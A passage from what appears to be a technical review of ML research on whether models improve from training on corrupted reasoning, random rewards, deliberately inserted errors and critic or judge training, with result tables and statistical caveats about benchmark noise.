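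#### Memorised test problems

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorised MATH-500 by giving it the first 60% of each problem and asking it to continue. It reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems, compared with 3.8% and 2.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark published after Qwen's release, its exact completion rate fell to zero. The model had evidently seen many of the MATH-500 problems in pretraining, and random rewards may have made it better at recalling the answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also argues that this kind of training activates memorised shortcuts.

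To test whether memorisation mattered, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems and trained the model on 700 of them at a time. Correct rewards gave steady gains. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains at best, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model. This is good evidence that memorisation matters, but the new problems were also a different kind of problem, made up of long expressions with no surrounding words. The researchers also had to use a graded reward, because the model almost never matched the long decimal answers exactly. Either change could have affected the result.

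They also found that the usual starting score was too low. The base model scored much higher without the chat template (the standard layout for conversations), and much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 only brought the model up to that level.

#### Evidence from other models

Neither clipping nor memorisation fully explains the gains from random rewards. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that the bias from clipping is too small to teach a model anything directly. They found that clipping makes a model's answers less varied, but that this alone does not improve them. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, but they tested mainly on MATH-500, so memorisation may still account for some of these gains.

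*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo 2 model with random rewards on questions that were strings of random tokens. When the prompt kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy on real test questions rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The model can't have learned the mathematics from these questions or rewards, so training must have brought out something it could already do.

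*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of RL with automatic rewards, treats the cause as an open question. A developer can still use the control without knowing the cause, and *Spurious Rewards* recommends including control runs and testing several model families. The second recommendation has had limited effect, since 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey use a Qwen model.

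### Models that imitate corrupted reasoning

Two studies from 2025 deliberately put corrupted text in the answers that a model learns to imitate, and their models still improved.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 4,600 long solutions by a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview. They then repeated the training with damaged versions. The scores are averages over four mathematics benchmarks:

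| Solutions used in training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7 |
| Correct solutions | 66.3 |
| Solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 50% of digits replaced at random | 64.2 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All reasoning steps deleted, leaving the final write-up | 49.5 |

The model kept most of its gain when trained on solutions with wrong answers or heavily corrupted numbers, but not when trained on solutions with shuffled steps. Li and colleagues conclude that the model was learning how a long solution is organised, including how to backtrack and try another approach. The differences between the milder kinds of corruption are too small to interpret. Of the 3.2 points lost with wrong answers, 2.5 came from AIME 2024, where the model solved three fewer of the 30 problems.

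These results seem to conflict with the sharp drop that Ouyang, T and Jin found after SFT on partly wrong data, probably because the two projects were teaching different things. A model can learn to check its work from a solution with bad arithmetic, but it can't learn correct medical facts from wrong ones.

#### Solving mazes with the wrong notes

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small models from scratch to find a path through a maze, with 500,000 mazes in each training set. Before the path, each example contained a trace, the step-by-step record of a standard search algorithm called A*. In one version of the training set, they replaced each trace with one from a different maze but kept the correct path.

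One training set used mazes without loops, and the other used mazes with randomly placed walls. The researchers also tested on cave-like mazes, which neither set contained. The figures are percentages of mazes solved:

| Training mazes | Traces | New mazes of the same kind | Cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0 | 0.1 |
| Without loops | Correct | 79.9 | 0.0 |
| Without loops | Swapped | 83.3 | 11.7 |
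| Random walls | Correct | 56.2 | 62.1 |
| Random walls | Swapped | 89.1 | 95.4 |

For the models trained on random walls, swapping the traces added 33 points on the cave-like mazes, but it added just as much on mazes like those in training. The models had become better at mazes in general, so this result only partly supports the paper's claim that corrupted traces improve generalisation. The models trained without loops give clearer evidence of better transfer, though 11.7% is still a low score.

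In a smaller experiment with 50,000 mazes, accuracy fell as the share of swapped traces grew, then recovered as the share approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than correctness. If this also holds for large pretrained models, a few bad examples among many good ones could do more harm than a uniformly bad set. The researchers fine-tuned one such model, Qwen3-8B, and report largely similar results for the main comparison.

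Both studies show that a model can improve from training on examples full of errors for reasons unrelated to the errors. They don't show that models learn from errors, because neither used the corrupted text as a contrast to something better. Comparing the trained model with the untrained one wouldn't reveal that the gain has another source, but comparing it with a model trained by SFT on the clean solutions would. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, training on the clean solutions gave a higher average score than training on any of the damaged versions.

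### How large a gain has to be

Far tests are often small, so chance can easily produce an apparent gain. GPQA Diamond, a common test of difficult science questions, has 198 questions. If a model answers 40% of them correctly, the standard error, which measures how much the score would typically vary with a different sample of similar questions, is

> √(0.4 × 0.6 / 198) = 0.035, or about 3.5 points

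On a 200-question test, the difference between two independent scores near 40% has a standard error of about 4.9 points, √2 times that of a single score. A gain from 40% to 42% is four more correct answers. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −8 to +12 points, so the result is compatible with a serious loss as well as a large gain. The test would need about 4,600 questions for the interval around a 2-point gain to just exclude zero.

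If both models answer the same questions, the developer can estimate the gain more precisely by comparing them question by question. Suppose the trained model gets 14 questions right that the untrained one got wrong, and gets 10 wrong that the untrained one got right. The net gain is again four questions, but the standard error of the difference is now about 2.5 points, so a two-point gain is still less than one standard error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to plan and analyse evaluations to reduce this kind of noise.

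These calculations account only for the choice of questions. Several seeds are also necessary, to measure how much the result would change if the developer trained the model again. Gupta and Joshi describe an RL experiment in which a judge supplied the reward and 5 of 10 seeds collapsed, mostly into empty answers. A developer who ran it once could have reported either a success or a complete failure.

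Testing at all six levels also raises the chance of a lucky result. With 20 independent benchmarks and no real effect, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show a gain whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero. The developer should therefore choose the main test of transfer before training, and report the scores on all the others.

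## Reasoning pairs with inserted errors: results in mathematics and outside it

Four studies trained models to prefer good answers to deliberately bad ones, then tested them on tasks that were not in the training data. Three of them trained on mathematics. *PORT* (2024), one of the earliest, replaces digits at random. *Subtle Errors in Reasoning* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RISE, a method in which a model puts small mistakes into its own correct solutions. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (Di, Han and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate model to write convincing solutions with wrong answers. The fourth study, *SeaPO* (Rao, Liao and colleagues, 2025), used general requests and had models rewrite good answers to contain chosen types of error.

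| Method | Models trained | Training data | Rejected answers | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PORT* | Falcon2-11B, Mistral-7B | Steps from 7,473 GSM8K solutions | Correct steps with random digits, or a weaker model's next steps | SFT on the same solutions |
| RISE | Qwen2 and Llama 3.1, 7 to 72 billion parameters | About 4,500 pairs for Qwen2-7B | The model's own correct steps with a small inserted error, plus ordinary wrong solutions | DPO on ordinary wrong solutions alone |
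| SeaPO | Llama 3 8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5 | 64,000 prompts from UltraFeedback | Good answers rewritten to contain errors | The same training with UltraFeedback's own weaker answers |
| Plausible negatives | Two sizes of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, all after RL | English problems from DAPO-Math, a competition set | Solutions from a model trained to be convincing and wrong | RL alone, or followed by DPO on the model's own wrong solutions |

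### Gains in mathematics

Falcon2-11B solved 54.66% of GSM8K's test problems before training, 55.43% after SFT on the correct steps and 58.91% after DPO on steps corrupted with random digits. *PORT* reports a relative gain of 7.77% over the model before training, but the gain over SFT is 3.5 percentage points. The model also improved on AQuA, a harder set of 254 multiple-choice algebra problems, from 31.50% to 35.04%, or nine more correct answers. Training on AQuA instead raised the GSM8K score to 57.70%, so training on either set improved results on the other. However, DPO came after SFT, so the DPO model had also trained for longer.

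RISE trains on both inserted and natural errors. The model attempts each problem five times, and one correct and one wrong attempt make an ordinary pair. The model then edits steps of the correct attempt by changing a value, swapping two terms or deleting one, which alters about ten tokens per step. The loss has three parts: DPO on single steps and their corrupted copies, DPO on whole solutions, and a small imitation term. To counter likelihood displacement, the imitation term applies only when a correct text has become less likely than under the reference model.

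Xu and colleagues also trained with each kind of pair on its own. The figures are percentages of test problems solved:

| Pairs used in training | Qwen2-7B, GSM8K | Qwen2-7B, MATH | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4 | 52.2 | 84.0 | 48.3 |
| Ordinary wrong solutions | 88.3 | 58.2 | 86.8 | 49.9 |
| Inserted errors | 88.0 | 58.1 | 86.6 | 50.3 |
| Both | 88.4 | 59.9 | 87.9 | 51.0 |

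The largest gain is 7.7 points on MATH (7.9 in the abstract), but ordinary wrong solutions alone produced a gain of 6.0 points. The runs with both kinds of wrong solution also had at least twice as many pairs, which may explain part of the extra gain. SFT on the same correct solutions brought Qwen2-7B to 87.8% and 59.1%, so the wrong answers added little in mathematics.

Stronger models benefit less. Qwen2.5-7B, a later release, scored 91.8% on GSM8K and 74.4% on MATH without this training, well above the trained Qwen2-7B. RISE added 1.1 and 0.7 points to these scores, and ordinary DPO added 0.7 and 0.6. The two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters gained between 0.3 and 1.4 points on GSM8K and MATH. Neither solved more of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, a hard competition. On Odyssey-MATH, another competition-level set, the Qwen model gained 3.7 points and the Llama model lost 0.4.

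#### Training a model to be convincingly wrong

Di and colleagues started from models already trained with RL on mathematics, which leaves less room for improvement. To make the rejected answers, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with a reversed reward. A well-formed solution with a wrong answer gets 1 point, plus bonuses based on how sound a reward model and a judge rate it. A solution with the right answer gets only the judge's bonus, and a badly formed one loses a point. This trains the model to make mistakes that are hard to notice. An automatic classifier found mainly false facts and misused theorems in these solutions, whereas ordinary wrong solutions mostly contained faulty logic.

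DPO on these plausible solutions gave small gains over RL alone. The average over five mathematics tests rose from 38.0% to 38.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 28.8% to 29.1% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 19.1% to 19.6% for Llama-3.1-8B. The paper's abstract reports an average improvement of 2.03% over RL, but its averages over all seven tests imply relative gains of 1.0 to 1.7%.

The other kinds of wrong answer gave worse results. After DPO on their own wrong solutions, all three models scored lower in mathematics than with RL alone, by as much as 3.0 points for Qwen2.5-3B. This seems to contradict RISE, where such pairs produced most of the gain. A likely reason is that RL had already penalised the models' ordinary mistakes, so the models had little left to learn from them through DPO.

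Another baseline was SFT on wrong solutions, an idea from *Learning from Mistakes* (2026). There, Qwen2.5-3B was fine-tuned on either correct or wrong solutions to general reasoning questions. Training on wrong solutions led to lower scores on similar questions (52.1% against 54.4%) but higher scores on mathematics (38.4% against 35.4%). Most of the mathematics gain comes from one test, AMC, where the scores of 40% and 30% are probably only four questions apart. When Di and colleagues used SFT on wrong solutions after RL, mathematics scores fell for all three models.

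Correct labels mattered in this comparison. When the generating model no longer had to reach a wrong answer, DPO lowered the mathematics average of a Qwen2.5-7B model without RL from 33.3% to 27.0%. With the full reward, DPO raised it from 33.3% to 34.5%.

### Logic, code and science questions

Both mathematics papers from 2024 claim that their gains extend beyond mathematics. On ARC-Challenge, a set of 1,172 science questions, Falcon2-11B scored 76.11% before training and 76.02% after DPO on random digits, a drop of one question. *PORT* reports a relative gain of 12%, from 16.67% to 18.67%, on a task that involves joining the last letters of several words. These scores are consistent with 25 and 28 correct answers out of 150, although the paper says the dataset has 500 items.

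*PORT* also randomised the digits in its weaker model's steps, since some steps would otherwise have been correct, so these errors were not purely natural. With Llama-7B as the weaker model, ARC rose to 77.05%, while GSM8K reached only 56.10% and AQuA fell slightly. The best ARC score, 77.70%, came from a larger mixture of both kinds of error. That is about 19 more correct answers than the untrained model gave, but it is the best of nine versions, so the gain could easily be luck.

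RISE has better evidence of transfer to code. After training only on mathematics, Qwen2-7B rose from 43.9% to 47.5% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, and Llama-3.1-8B rose from 60.3% to 67.6%. Ordinary DPO reached 45.1% and 65.2%, so the inserted errors account for about four more tasks in each model. On MBPP, another programming test, the gains were 0.2 and 1.2 points. When Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B on programming problems instead, it scored 47.6% on HumanEval, almost the same as after training on mathematics, so the mathematics pairs probably did not teach the model anything specific about programming.

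Results on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, were less clear. The share of puzzles solved rose by less than a point for both models. The share of individual cells filled in correctly rose from 21.5% to 23.2% for Qwen2-7B but fell from 13.5% to 12.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. Ordinary DPO did worse on cells, at 20.8% for Qwen2-7B and 8.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

SFT nearly matched RISE on MATH, but outside mathematics it cut Qwen2-7B's HumanEval score from 43.9% to 31.1% and its share of correct cells from 21.5% to 12.5%. Much of RISE's advantage over SFT on these tests therefore comes from avoiding the drops SFT caused.

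Di and colleagues tested their models on ARC and on the much smaller GPQA Diamond. The table gives percentages of correct answers:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, ARC | Qwen2.5-3B, ARC | Llama-3.1-8B, ARC | Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | Qwen2.5-3B, GPQA | Llama-3.1-8B, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0 | 69.1 | 56.7 | 32.8 | 32.3 | 24.8 |
| RL alone | 85.7 | 80.7 | 69.8 | 39.9 | 32.3 | 30.8 |
| RL, then DPO on own wrong solutions | 85.9 | 75.9 | 78.5 | 35.9 | 21.2 | 21.2 |
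| RL, then DPO on solutions from a generator trained with a judge | 88.4 | 81.7 | 59.3 | 35.9 | 32.8 | 27.8 |
| RL, then DPO on plausible solutions | 90.4 | 81.1 | 69.0 | 36.4 | 34.9 | 31.3 |

The paper highlights two of these results, Qwen2.5-7B's rise on ARC and Llama-3.1-8B's score on GPQA, as evidence of better general reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B's gain on ARC is large, at 56 more correct answers than with RL alone, but the other two models changed by +5 and −9. On GPQA, the three models changed by −7, +5 and +1, a net loss of one correct answer.

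The ARC scores also vary too much to be a simple measure of reasoning. After RL, Llama-3.1-8B scored between 59.3% and 78.5%, depending only on which wrong mathematics solutions it then trained on. It can hardly have learned or forgotten that much science from them, but some runs may have changed how reliably it gives its answer in the expected form. The two GPQA scores of 21.2% suggest the same problem, because guessing among four options would give 25%.

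### Whether gains follow the type of error

SeaPO gives the most direct test of whether a model improves where its training errors were. Rao and colleagues had each model insert errors of correctness (wrong facts or calculations), logic, or hallucination (invented information) into good answers. They trained mainly with KTO, a relative of DPO that uses single answers marked good or bad instead of pairs. These are the scores for Qwen2.5-7B:

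| Errors inserted | MATH | GSM8K | BBH | HumanEval | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 47.2 | 72.5 | 67.5 | 88.7 | 72.8 | 42.4 |
| Any error | 56.6 | 70.8 | 68.6 | 87.6 | 72.9 | 55.6 |
| Logic | 54.5 | 71.8 | 65.2 | 89.0 | 72.7 | 59.5 |
| Correctness | 54.7 | 69.6 | 65.4 | 89.3 | 72.8 | 57.8 |
| Hallucination | 53.7 | 74.4 | 66.7 | 89.3 | 72.5 | 60.8 |
| Logic and correctness, in separate answers | 52.9 | 79.8 | 69.4 | 87.7 | 73.2 | 52.6 |
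| All three, in separate answers | 56.5 | 75.4 | 67.0 | 88.6 | 72.5 | 60.2 |

BBH is a collection of hard reasoning tasks, MMLU tests knowledge, and TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Rao and colleagues conclude that training on the errors most common in a task improves performance on that task. The TruthfulQA results fit this conclusion, since hallucination errors gave the best score of any single type, although logic errors were only 1.3 points behind. The results on MATH, GSM8K and BBH do not fit it. Asking for any error worked best on MATH, and hallucination errors beat both logic and correctness errors on GSM8K and BBH. Logic and correctness errors each lowered the GSM8K score when used alone, but mixing them raised it by 7.3 points.

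When the inserted errors were minor, the MATH score also rose by 10.1 points while the GSM8K score fell by 8.1. The starting scores may explain this difference. Xu and colleagues tested the same model without SeaPO training, using different prompts and scoring, and measured 74.4% on MATH and 91.8% on GSM8K. SeaPO's best model is still far below those figures, so part of its gain may only make up for points lost to an unsuitable test format.

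The other three models were trained on all three types of error. Llama 3 8B gained 18.8 points on TruthfulQA but lost 2.2 on MATH, 2.9 on GSM8K and 5.6 on BBH. The paper reports that this model's average rose, but that average counts TruthfulQA twice. Without TruthfulQA, the average fell from 62.6% to 61.0%. The largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, gained 3.8 to 5.2 points on MATH, GSM8K and BBH but almost nothing on TruthfulQA.

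RISE supports the idea of targeting errors in one respect. GPT-4o sorted the mistakes that Qwen2-7B made on MATH, and training with RISE had reduced the kinds it inserts, including substitutions and omitted terms, while ordinary DPO had not. But other mistakes, mainly misunderstandings of the problem, became more common after both kinds of training. Naming the errors to insert also made little difference to the MATH score, which was 59.9% with carefully designed instructions and 59.7% when the model was simply asked to introduce an error.

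### Preference training without inserted errors

*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured how well preference training in general carries over to a new domain. It trained two models in one domain and tested them in that domain and another, with a judge comparing their outputs to human-written references. After SFT and DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, Llama-3.1-8B's win rate rose from 45.0% to 89.9% on Reddit posts and from 16.0% to 58.1% on news articles.

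Most of DPO's gain on Reddit posts carried over to news. Compared with SFT alone, it added 30.3 points on Reddit posts and 22.0 on news. Karouzos and colleagues describe DPO as brittle because its win rates in the two domains differ by 31.8 points, compared with 3.8 for GRPO. But the untrained model already had a gap of 29.0 points. GRPO's gap is smaller because it did much worse than DPO on Reddit posts, at 62.6%, and almost the same on news, at 58.8%.

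With advice, by contrast, hardly any of the gain transferred. After training on engineering questions, the same model's win rate rose from 54.6% to 64.0% on engineering but only from 61.4% to 62.0% on cooking. The study nevertheless calls this task largely unaffected by the change of domain, because the gap is small. When the judge was told to penalise answers in the wrong style for cooking, the win rate was lower still, at 57.6%.

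Adding data from the second domain worked better than any choice of training method. DPO reached 78.5% on news when a larger model wrote the preferred summaries for news articles, compared with 62.9% when the larger model wrote them for Reddit posts. With a tenth of the news data, DPO still reached 77.1%. The resulting summaries were less varied, and about 10% followed the same template. The study is indirect evidence about mathematics because it has no reasoning tasks and tests each pair of domains in only one direction.

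### All results by distance from the training task

The table gives changes in percentage points. "Starting model" means the untrained model, except for plausible negatives, where it is the model after RL. The comparison runs are SFT for *PORT*, DPO on ordinary wrong solutions for RISE and plausible negatives, and KTO on UltraFeedback's own answers for SeaPO. Where a cell has several figures, the models are in this order:

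- RISE: Qwen2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B.
- Plausible negatives: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.1-8B.
- SeaPO: Llama 3 8B, then Qwen2.5 at 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

| Distance | Test | Method | Change from starting model | Change from comparison run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics like the training data | GSM8K | *PORT* | +4.3 | +3.5 |
| | GSM8K | RISE | +3.0, +3.9 | +0.1, +1.1 |
| | MATH | RISE | +7.7, +2.7 | +1.7, +1.1 |
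| | AQuA | RISE | +3.2, +5.5 | – |
| | Average of five tests | Plausible negatives | +0.5, +0.3, +0.4 | +0.6, +3.3, +1.1 |
| Other mathematics | AQuA | *PORT* | +3.5 | +4.3 |
| | SVAMP (word problems) | RISE | +2.3, +1.8 | – |
| Logic and symbols | Joining last letters | *PORT* | +2.0 | +1.3 |
| | ZebraLogic, whole puzzles | RISE | +0.3, +0.7 | +0.3, +0.3 |
| | ZebraLogic, cells | RISE | +1.7, −1.5 | +2.4, +3.2 |
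| Code | MBPP | RISE | +0.2, +1.2 | +0.4, +0.8 |
| | HumanEval | RISE | +3.6, +7.3 | +2.4, +2.4 |
| Science questions | ARC | *PORT* | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| | ARC | Plausible negatives | +4.8, +0.4, −0.8 | +4.5, +5.3, −9.5 |
| | GPQA Diamond | Plausible negatives | −3.5, +2.5, +0.5 | +0.5, +13.6, +10.1 |
| Varied tests after training on general requests | MATH | SeaPO | −2.2, +0.5, +9.3, +3.8 | −2.3, +3.1, +9.7, +3.8 |
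| | GSM8K | SeaPO | −2.9, +3.1, +2.9, +5.1 | −3.1, +7.7, +2.0, +3.9 |
| | BBH | SeaPO | −5.6, −0.9, −0.5, +5.2 | −4.7, +1.3, +7.6, +5.8 |
| | HumanEval | SeaPO | +4.0, −1.3, −0.1, −0.6 | +2.0, −1.3, −2.3, −0.7 |
| | MMLU | SeaPO | −1.0, −0.2, −0.3, −0.4 | −0.6, +0.1, −0.4, −0.4 |
| | TruthfulQA, best answer | SeaPO | +18.8, +8.8, +17.8, +1.0 | +16.1, +7.8, +9.2, +0.5 |
| | TruthfulQA, all true answers | SeaPO | +14.3, +9.0, +11.6, −0.1 | +9.8, +7.0, +5.6, −0.5 |
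| A second domain, no inserted errors | News, after Reddit summaries | DPO, Llama-3.1-8B | +42.1 | +22.0 over SFT |
| | Cooking, after engineering | DPO, Llama-3.1-8B | +0.6 | – |
| | Safety on violence, after cybercrime | KTO, OLMo-3-7B | +28.3 | – |

### What separates the gains that transferred

RISE provides the strongest evidence that gains from inserted errors transfer to other tasks. It beat ordinary DPO in all eight comparisons on logic and code. Most margins are small, the two models were evaluated on the same tests, and the extra pairs may have helped, but chance alone is unlikely to explain such a consistent result. Outside mathematics, inserted errors probably add a point or two beyond what ordinary wrong solutions provide, at least for small models from 2024.

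The kind of test seems to matter more than its distance from the training task. Training improved scores little on tests that require knowledge or skill a small model lacks, such as MMLU, GPQA Diamond and AIME 2024. The larger gains came on TruthfulQA, HumanEval and, for one model, ARC, where a model may have more ability than its score before training reflects. This pattern fits the view that training on such pairs mostly brings out abilities a model already has. That view could also explain why the gains shrink in newer models, whose developers have probably already brought out much of the same ability.

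Errors close to the model's own may also transfer better. RISE, which has each model corrupt its own solutions, improved coding performance in both model families. The generator of plausible solutions was built from Qwen2.5-7B, the only model that gained much on ARC. Random digits, which don't resemble real mistakes, did not improve ARC scores. But this is only a good guess, because the studies differ in too many other ways and no study compared the methods on one model. Using a sound kind of answer only as the rejected example may also hurt transfer. *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* addresses this problem.

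Nearly all of these tests score final answers or finished programs, so they do not measure whether the reasoning improved. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, lists targeted error insertion among methods that make reasoning more faithful, but checking this would need a different kind of test. *From Proof to Program* (2025) describes training pairs that would suit such a test. Its method uses GPT-4.1 to rewrite passages of good solutions so that they skip steps or rely on the output of code, and keeps only rewrites that preserve the correct results. Both solutions in each pair therefore have correct results, so a model trained on them cannot succeed by recognising wrong answers.

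## Training models to find and repair inserted errors

Training a model to find or repair an inserted error requires it to locate the damage, which training on preference pairs does not. Someone usually takes expert work, such as a published proof or working code, damages it in one place, and records the change. Models can also be trained on natural errors, as with the conceptual reasoning judge, but then an expert has to find and rate each one.

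A model can be rewarded for a verdict, an explanation or a repair. A verdict that the text is sound or flawed is the easiest to score, because a program can compare it with the label. But a model can give the right verdict for a bad reason, such as objecting to the correct subtraction in the notebook solution. Rewarding the explanation avoids this, but a person or a judge then has to decide whether the explanation matches the recorded error. In programming, running the tests shows whether a repair works.

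Whichever reward a developer uses, the gain may not extend to natural errors.

### CriticGPT and bugs inserted by hand

In an early and unusually well-documented test of this kind of training, OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that writes critiques of code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, then described each bug as if they had caught it in code review. In one case, a function was supposed to create several separate lists, but the edited version created several references to a single list, so a change to one would change them all.

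The contractors also had access to a critic model, and OpenAI asked them to check that it missed each new bug in at least one of three attempts. They did not always do this, but the rule made the bugs noticeably subtler. The paper's token counts imply that the training data contained about 7,300 edited answers and 5,700 unedited ones.

CriticGPT's reward in RL came from a model trained on contractors' rankings of several critiques of the same edited program, not directly from the record of the bug. The record mainly helped the contractors, who agreed more often about which critique was better when they knew of a specific bug to look for. The finished system also used a search procedure that produced 28 critiques of each program and picked one based on the reward model's score and the number of passages criticised.

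#### Results on inserted and natural bugs

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs kept out of training, and CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than the human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and typically spent about 50 minutes on each program.

The natural bugs came from ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated poorly because of a clear fault. On these bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 62.8% of comparisons, and to ordinary ChatGPT's in 62.7%. CriticGPT's advantage carried over, but it was smaller than on the inserted bugs. Comparing the two sets is a little unfair to CriticGPT, because a person had already found every natural bug in the test. These bugs were easier for people to catch than the inserted ones, so human reviewers did better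 against CriticGPT. The test can't measure how well CriticGPT finds natural bugs that people miss.

When McAleese and colleagues trained critics only on unedited programs, the critics did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs, according to automatic scoring by GPT-4. This is good evidence that training on inserted bugs can help critics with natural ones. The researchers suspect that contractors ranked critiques less consistently without a known bug, which produced a worse reward model. If so, the inserted bugs helped mostly by making the rankings more reliable.

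Without the search procedure, CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. It could be less thorough on natural bugs than ordinary ChatGPT, which had trained with far more compute, but it still did better than a version of ChatGPT trained with a similar amount.

#### Invented faults

A critic that makes more claims catches more bugs but also invents more faults. CriticGPT invented faults and raised trivial objections less often than ChatGPT, but much more often than people did. In one program, it correctly found that users could get around a check meant to confine them to a single folder, but it also criticized the program for opening files in read-only mode. People who started from CriticGPT's critiques wrote more complete reviews than people working alone and invented fewer faults than CriticGPT did on its own.

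The researchers also tried CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT claimed to have found a problem, a second contractor read the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the answers first rated flawless. This suggests some transfer beyond code, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT claimed to have found a problem, and a confident critique may have persuaded some contractors.

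An early critic without the search procedure did not significantly help contractors decide which of two programs correctly solved a hard competition problem. The contractors had 20 minutes and could not run either program. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve these problems, so it is not surprising that a single critique from a similar model missed the bugs.

### Judges trained on generated labels

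Human contractors are expensive, but a model can make both the error and the label without them. In *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024), a project at Meta, a model first answers a user's instruction normally. It then writes a closely related instruction and a good answer to that one, which serves as the worse answer to the original. The worse answer is therefore fluent and careful but answers a different question.

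The judge in training, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, compares the two answers by writing out its reasoning and then a verdict. It does this up to 15 times for each pair. A program keeps one attempt with the right verdict, and SFT teaches the judge to imitate it. The researchers repeated this for five rounds, using the latest judge to write new reasoning but restarting the training from the original Llama model each time. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a test of whether judges pick the better of two answers:

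| RewardBench category | Before training | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 75.4 | 88.3 |
| Chat | 97.6 | 96.6 |
| Chat Hard | 58.9 | 84.2 |
| Safety | 69.2 | 91.5 |
| Reasoning | 78.5 | 81.0 |

All 20,582 training instructions were reasoning questions, but the judge's reasoning score rose by only 2.5 points, while its safety score rose by 22.3. The judge probably learned to check whether an answer does what the user asked, which is useful in many subjects but doesn't help much with finding a faulty step. The rise on Chat Hard is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks, because many of the worse answers in Chat Hard come from LLMBar, an older test set whose bad answers, like those in the training data, respond to a related but different instruction.

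Gains were smaller on two other tests. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations, agreement with people's choices rose from 77.8% to 78.9%. GPT-4 reached 79.1%, so there may not have been much room for improvement. On HelpSteer2, another set with human ratings, accuracy rose from 65.5% to 71.0%.

Wang, Kulikov and colleagues also tried asking a model directly for a bad answer. This raised the RewardBench score from 75.4 to 80.7, while changing the instruction raised it to 83.8 with the same set of original instructions. (The 88.3 isn't comparable because it came after more rounds.) Asking directly therefore gave more than half of the gain that changing the instruction did. It may have gained less because its bad answers were too obviously bad.

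#### Flaws added to proofs

A small, informal experiment used RL to train OpenAI's o4-mini to find subtle mistakes in mathematical proofs. It took 2,000 proofs from ProofWiki, an online collection, and used GPT-4.1 to insert the mistakes. GPT-4.1 is weaker at mathematics than o4-mini, so the experiment relied on mistakes being easier to insert than to find.

For each proof, o4-mini stated its confidence, from 0 to 100%, that the proof was correct. The reward was 1 minus the gap between that confidence and the truth (100% for a correct proof, 0% for a flawed one), so 80% confidence in a flawed proof earned 0.2. This formula favours extreme answers, although it was meant to encourage the model to report its uncertainty honestly. If a proof has a 70% chance of being correct, a model that answers 70% earns 0.58 on average, while one that answers 100% earns 0.70.

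The test used solutions that several models had written for two 2025 competitions, the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Human experts had graded these solutions, and the mistakes in them were the models' own, not inserted. On the USAMO, the trained o4-mini's totals differed from the experts' by an average of 5.91 points out of 42, 46% less than before training. It graded more accurately than o3, a stronger OpenAI model. It also improved on the IMO, but o3 was more accurate there.

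Three open models got better at the inserted mistakes but hardly any better at grading the competitions. Qwen 3 8B's reward on inserted mistakes rose by 23%, compared with 13% for o4-mini, but o4-mini improved more at grading, so progress on inserted mistakes was a poor guide to progress on natural ones. o4-mini may have generalised better because it is a stronger model, but it was also trained through a different service, which may explain part of the difference.

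Harsher grading alone can't explain why the trained model's scores moved closer to those of the experts, who grade harshly. When the trained o4-mini chose the best of four solutions to each USAMO problem, o3's total rose by 32%, and lowering every score equally would not have changed which solutions o4-mini chose. Each competition has only six problems, so the result still needs repeating on a larger set.

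### Valid and fallacious arguments

Outside mathematics and code, a program cannot always confirm that an argument is valid. In *Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Singh (2026) had GPT-4 write 703 pairs of arguments, each with one valid and one fallacious version, and checked them by hand. One pair begins with a man who has not eaten for 12 hours. The valid version concludes that he is probably hungry, and the fallacious one that he must be a terrible guitar player.

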